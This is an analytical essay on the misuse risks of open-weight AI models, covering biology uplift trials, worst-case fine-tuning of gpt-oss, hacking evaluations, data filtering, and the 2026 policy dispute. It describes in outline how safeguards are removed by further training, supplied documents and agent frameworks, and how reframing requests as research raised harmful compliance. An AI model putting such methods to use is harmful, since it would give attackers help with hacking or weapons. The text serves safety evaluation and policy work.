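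Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, so their result should not be applied to models from late 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. The participants were also novices, so the trial does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill, or a group like Aum Shinrikyo with money and some scientific staff. Trained people are more likely to succeed even without AI, and they know better what to ask it. They may gain more from AI than the novices did, although there are far fewer of them.

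The 5 or 6 percent figure also cannot be used as the value of s for an attempt at mass harm. An attacker would have to do more than complete a sequence of laboratory tasks under supervision in a room somebody else has equipped, and every further step would lower the chance of success. The trial is useful mainly for comparing people with and without AI, and it did not clearly show which group did better.

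### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how much harm an open-weight model could do by training a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how they trained the model for biology on tasks related to creating a threat, with access to the web, and for hacking on security puzzles, as an agent that could write and run code.

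This test is more demanding than removing a model's refusals, which adds no new ability. OpenAI's researchers also tried to make the model more capable, as a well-funded attacker might. The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" level of its own risk scale in both fields. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models do, but not substantially more. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

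OpenAI had an interest in the result because it wanted to release the model. It also measured danger with computer-based evaluations, and Hong and colleagues' trial shows that such scores only loosely predict what people achieve in a laboratory. Here that weakness makes the conclusion safer, because a model that answers questions poorly is unlikely to help much in a laboratory.

A more serious limitation is that the worst case can get worse after release, because others can train the published weights with better methods or connect them to agent frameworks that did not exist at the time of the test. The estimate applied to what OpenAI's team could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025.

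When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, even a version trained to be dangerous fell short of o3, but open models have advanced a long way since then. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, ten months after gpt-oss, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released in December 2025. It also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI estimates that, across all kinds of tasks, the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026.

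None of these comparisons measures biological danger directly. A model can improve at programming without becoming more useful in a laboratory, and Kimi K3 shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. But it would be unreasonable to cite the gpt-oss result as reassurance about the open models of late 2026 without repeating the worst-case test on each of them.

A further weakness of the comparison with other open models is that it measures only *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already public. But a series of small increases can each pass this test and still add up to a large one. As a hypothetical example, if each release makes open models 5 percent more useful to an attacker than the last,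 14 releases will nearly double their usefulness, even though no single release substantially advanced what was available.

### Digital and physical limits

The hacking and biology results can't be compared directly because they come from different kinds of test. In the hacking tests, the model worked mostly or entirely alone, and AISI did not measure how much its models would help a human attacker. In the biology tests, people did the laboratory work with the model's advice. Still, the tests reflect a real difference between the two fields. An agent asked to break into a network may succeed, because every step happens on computers it can operate, whereas a model that only produces text can give someone seeking a biological weapon at most a plan.

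Failure is also a smaller setback in hacking than in biology. A failed hacking attempt with a cheap model costs a few dollars and can be over within hours, and it is usually clear immediately whether a step has worked. A failed biological procedure uses up materials and possibly weeks, and the person may not know that it has failed, let alone why. Suppose each attempt of either kind has a 10 percent chance of success. Someone who can make one attempt a day has a 65 percent chance of succeeding within ten days. Someone who needs three months for each attempt would have to keep going for two and a half years to reach the same probability, without running out of money or attracting attention.

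Software can also be copied perfectly. Once one person has built a working attack, anyone with the file can use it against every vulnerable machine. A written biological procedure does not transfer skill, so each person who tries to follow it has to acquire the materials and do the work again. An engineered disease would be an exception at the last stage, because it would spread by itself. Bostrom's example of a germ that kills billions after a single release depends on this.

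So requests go furthest where the likely harm is more limited. Most successful hacking leads to theft, spying or disruption, which can be very expensive but rarely kills many people. Hackers could kill people by attacking hospitals or power systems, and these tests don't show that such systems are harder to enter than an office network. However, taking control of a computer does not by itself cause a lasting disaster. A biological attack could do much more harm, but it requires laboratory work.

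### Which limits will move

A model's lack of skill is the least durable limit on hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but within the same year its successors succeeded in every completed run. Endurance has been improving too, judging by Kimi K3's longer attacks and GLM-5.3's completed scenarios. The price is falling, and refusals already do little to restrict the leading Chinese open models. Open models of 2026 often fail halfway through an attack, but dismissing the prediction for that reason means relying on a limit that has moved considerably in a single year.

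A developer can slow this down for a particular model by leaving dangerous material out of its training, as Moonshot says it did with hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This works only as long as nobody publishes an equally capable model that was trained on that material.

Defenders who watch a network are a more lasting obstacle because they can improve along with the attackers, but no test described here included them. AISI's hardened network had security software but nobody to respond to it. How often a model would succeed against an alert security team is probably the largest unknown in the evidence on hacking, since the models in these tests had no reason to avoid being noticed.

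In biology, too, the limits that come from a person's lack of knowledge can loosen, and some already have considerably. It is less clear whether the limits that come from a lack of manual skill can. A model cannot give somebody practice, but better guidance might reduce the practice needed, and the interval in Hong and colleagues' trial includes both a trivial and a substantial benefit. If machines did more of the handwork, skill would be less of a barrier, which would make biology more like hacking.

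A more capable model does not remove the need for materials, equipment and time. A better plan may waste less of each, but living things still grow at their own pace, and anyone who has to buy supplies still needs a seller. These limits are the sceptic's strongest argument. They reduce s for mass harm most for an isolated individual with no laboratory, and least for an organisation or state that already has one.

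## Whether safer training and stronger defence can limit the harm

A person can accept that somebody will ask a capable open-access AI to do harm and still expect little harm to result. They might think developers can publish models without the dangerous abilities, so that a copy with its safeguards removed would comply with a harmful request but be unable to fulfil it. They might also think open models help defenders at least as much as they help attackers.

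### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training

After a model has learned from a huge collection of text, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. This hides what the model knows without erasing it, so people can quickly undo the refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing text about dangerous biology before training, so that there would be no hidden knowledge to recover.

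Their filter had two stages. The first searched the training data for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The second stage used a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to discard. Because the first stage only matched words, the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used in training.

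The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design but different filtering. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, removing 8 to 9 percent of all documents.

They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 percent on the original test, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, while their scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

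The researchers attacked their own models by training them on biology papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Existing safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The best of those safeguards also failed quickly when the researchers trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia text, but the filtering did not.

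O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $140 if each chip rented for $4 an hour. Suitable text is harder to get. The papers and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and they expect truly dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. That difficulty would stop most individuals, but probably not a state that already employs the specialists. If somebody retrained a filtered model and published the result, everyone else could have it for free.

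### Knowledge that the user supplies

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the summary. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. Adding a treatment that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material prevented this. But every defence failed when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied them with text.

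This matters for agents with a web browser, such as ChaosGPT. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, so the model adds little. That is fair for single facts, but less convincing for an agent that could read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan. Their experiment doesn't settle the matter, because they designed the questions so that a layperson could answer them from the summary, and good scores therefore show only that the filtered models could find answers in a text they were given.

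The models were also small, and the researchers did not train them as chatbots or agents. Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general behaviour, such as a willingness to write abuse, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that, so far, filtering out a whole field of science seems to have a lasting effect but filtering out a narrow topic does not, and that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering can remove an ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as hacking is to computer security.

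For now, safeguards hold up poorly when people alter a model. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study in which researchers got past the protections of all 21 open-weight models they altered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so developers can only hope to make this take more work.

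### A filtered model from Moonshot

Moonshot applied filtering to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the filtering. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified Moonshot's figures at the time of the report.

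The filtering therefore removed about a tenth of the model's measured hacking ability. If the scores are shares of tasks completed, the filtered model failed 19 percent of tasks, twice as many as the unfiltered version. But an attacker can often try again. If the filtered model had an 81 percent chance of completing each task and its attempts were independent, two attempts would give it a 96 percent chance, compared with 90.5 percent for a single attempt by the unfiltered version. The filtered model probably fails some tasks every time, so a second attempt would help less than this.

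The effect may have been small because Moonshot filtered too late. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from two later phases of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot also kept the model's general programming skills, and a good programmer can work out a lot about hacking. Those skills would be hard to remove without making the model useless to most customers.

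Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest aim, because the models most capable at hacking are closed. A developer could meet it and still publish the best hacking model that anyone can download.

Filtering also has a drawback for defenders. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. The more hacking ability a developer removes from a model, the less useful the model will presumably be for this work. Safer training and stronger defence, the two reasons for expecting little harm, therefore conflict in computer security.

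### The July 2026 letter

The argument that defenders benefit from open models became prominent after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American research. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 27 July it had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*.

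The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue against prohibiting them. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and rehearse their responses. Closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories expect the many researchers who can examine an open model to find its weaknesses and improve its safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software.

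There is good support for the claim that open-weight models help research. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study what filtering does. Sirisha Rambhatla, who works on the tests at Waterloo, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" even though her team broke through the protections of every model it tried.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker. When programmers find a flaw in a program, its maker can publish a corrected version that replaces the old one on most machines. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version too, but anyone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old version.

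Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and many of the smaller companies build products on them. Companies that investigate attacks signed too. CrowdStrike, which later exposed Vapor Panda's campaign, signed the first version. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) adds Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, whose research teams have documented criminals' use of open models. These companies support open weights even though they know the danger well, but they also sell protection against it, and they signed before the ARTEX and Cairn campaigns became public.

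### An investigation with GLM-5.2

The best example for the signatories' argument was only days old. Hugging Face had used an open model to investigate the July break-in after the safeguards on closed models blocked the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identifies the model as GLM-5.2, which staff ran on the company's own machines. They used it to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days, and the passwords and keys in the log never left the company.

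This is strong evidence that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but weaker evidence that defenders need one, since a provider could agree in advance to lift its restrictions for trusted defenders. According to Help Net Security, Hugging Face later joined an OpenAI programme of this kind. Defenders would still have to send sensitive data to another company, and the programme would not help organisations that had not joined before an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own machines, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

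Few victims could do what Hugging Face did, because few have the necessary staff and hardware, which it has as an AI company. GLM-5.2 was also available to attackers, and the Cairn group was using it within weeks. Counting useful and harmful cases cannot show whether attackers or defenders gained more, because when a defender quietly fixes a flaw, there is no incident to report.

### Where attackers may gain more

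Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July, it published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, since the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate businesses.

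He disagreed that open models necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely". His main example was biology, where he worried that sufficiently capable models could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines.

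Much of this disagreement concerns time. Let A be the time attackers need to turn a new weakness into an attack, and D the time defenders need to fix that weakness. If D is longer than A, people are exposed for D − A. Suppose A is 10 days and D is 20, so the exposure lasts 10 days. If an open model halves both, the exposure falls to 5 days. But if the model cuts A to 1 day and D only to 15, because people still have to test and install the fix, the exposure rises to 14 days even though the defenders are faster than before.

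In computer security, stronger defence may or may not limit the harm. A program's owner can use an open model to find flaws before release, when no attacker has access to the program. The open models that did well in A Security's test could do this. But many organisations install security fixes late or never. The agent in Operation Snowball used a flaw from 2013. The victim had ignored this known flaw for more than a decade, so a better model for finding flaws would not have helped.

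In biology, D is much longer, and faster computers can shorten only part of it because people still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Amodei's argument about defence is therefore strong, but his argument about attack relies on what future models may do. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed even with AI from mid-2025, so A was not short for them. Amodei's company sells closed models, and some critics had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. He proposes to settle the question by testing models before release, which would not automatically favour his side.

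### Two baselines for the same release

The two camps can also disagree because they compare a new model with different things. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, judge the marginal risk of open models against either closed models or existing technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. Analysts specify the threat, estimate the risk without open models, and examine existing defences. They then gather evidence of how much risk open models add, consider how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and state their uncertainties and assumptions.

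Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to research on seven kinds of misuse, including hacking, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. For example, researchers might show that a model answers a dangerous question but not check whether a search engine does too. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that the risk was low. They were writing in February 2024, when Llama 2 was among the best-known open models, and said that the risk would change as models and defences did.

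Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain crime, and 10 would succeed with only web search, 30 with the best open model already available, and 40 with a new model. The new model adds 30 successful crimes compared with web search, but 10 compared with the available model.

Both answers are correct. The comparison with web search measures how much open models as a whole have helped criminals, which matters to a government considering general rules. For the new model's developer, the comparison with the available model matters because it measures what one more release would change. Both comparisons should also include the effect on defence. If defenders using the new model could stop 15 of the 40 crimes, 25 would succeed, which is fewer than without the release.

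How much capability Kimi K3 added depends heavily on the baseline. It scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, about 8 points more than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. If the baseline is a search engine, the fair comparison is with a person using one, since a search engine cannot write an attack itself. UK AISI and CAISI did not report such a score. If that score were close to zero, Kimi K3 would have added about 32 points, four times its gain over GLM-5.2.

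In CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism describes a test that compared 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with web search on harmful requests related to terrorism. For each request, his team ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would find in a comparable time, and graded how much more the model provided. About a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave real assistance beyond what the searches found. Fifteen models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information.

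A model could easily meet the "at least one" threshold, since each gave about 90 answers on average. The test also measured only what models wrote, not what a person could then do. But each request was a single message with no second attempt, so a persistent user might have got more help. Closed models were not reliably safer than open ones. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The clearest difference was between ordinary models and two that had been stripped of their safeguards, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

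Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a record of real cases. CTC Sentinel reports that it includes more than 30 AI-assisted plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths. As these cases illustrate, not everyone who uses AI for violence wants to destroy humanity. The total does not show how many of the deaths AI caused, because some of the attackers might have carried out their attacks without it.

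### Testing a model as an attacker would

If somebody will deliberately misuse a model, its developer cannot judge a release only by how the model behaves with ordinary users. Hadley proposes that any developer planning to release the weights of a leading model should first try to remove its refusals, and then publish the results. He knew of no major open-weight release that had included such a test. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss seems to be at least a partial exception, since the researchers deliberately trained the model to be dangerous.

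A realistic test should do more than remove the model's refusals, because an attacker could also train the model on new material, give it documents and connect it to an agent framework. Every defence in *Deep Ignorance* failed against a combined attack, which suggests that testers should try these methods together.

The official test of Kimi K3 was more limited. UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted model before Moonshot published the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that they ran only some of their evaluations because of how it was hosted. Their results therefore apply to a version that Moonshot could still control, and outsiders could not yet know what an altered copy would do.

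Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts some testing. The signatories of the July letter want rigorous evaluation, including by people acting as attackers. Amodei wants testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for less capable ones such as those from startups and universities. Hadley says his article is not "a case against publishing weights", but he thinks a controlled release, or none, may be right when a model is highly capable and its refusals can be removed.

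It is harder to decide what to do when a test gives a worrying but uncertain result. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. This approach avoids giving up definite benefits because of a speculative danger, and it prevents established companies from using vague fears to exclude competitors. But a model with open weights cannot be withdrawn after harm is demonstrated. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense if the likely harm is limited and repairable, as with many data thefts, but much less sense if the model might help somebody start a pandemic.

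### Delayed and staged release

A developer can also postpone the decision. TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reports that OpenAI delayed its open model indefinitely in July 2025 to run more safety tests. OpenAI published the model the following month. In a staged release, the developer first gives people partial access, for example by hosting the model, and watches how they use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that this lets the developer change its safeguards or its plans before the weights are public.

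Moonshot followed this order with Kimi K3, planning to publish the weights within 11 days of the hosted launch. That was long enough for a preliminary government test but too short to learn much about misuse. The hosted stage is useful only if the developer is willing to cancel the release of the weights, which is harder once it has announced a date.

Delaying a model's release also gives defenders time, but how much this helps depends on what they can do in that time. Three extra months might be enough to find and correct many flaws in widely used software, but would help little against a new disease if the defence takes years to develop. Meanwhile, customers and honest researchers have to wait, and another developer may publish a similar model.

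### Duties for hosting services

Few people can run the largest models at home, so many would-be attackers will need a company to host one. Hadley proposes duties for model repositories, hosting platforms and *inference providers*, the companies that run models for customers. He thinks inference providers are especially well placed to check customers who make large-scale use of models stripped of their safeguards.

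The check should probably focus on who the customer is. In Hadley's test, changing the stated purpose of the same request from open malice to research raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent, so a stated purpose is poor evidence of intent. Filters based only on the request can also block innocent people, as Hugging Face discovered. Once a host has verified a hospital's security team, it can accept questions from the team that it would refuse from a stranger. These checks reduce customers' privacy, and small providers may find them expensive.

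Such duties would bind only hosts in countries that imposed them, which is one reason Hadley calls the size of a model a "logistics barrier rather than a safety property". A group with enough money could also avoid hosts by buying its own hardware. Checks on customers are therefore likely to work best against individuals with few resources, who are the largest group of possible attackers, and worst against organisations and states.
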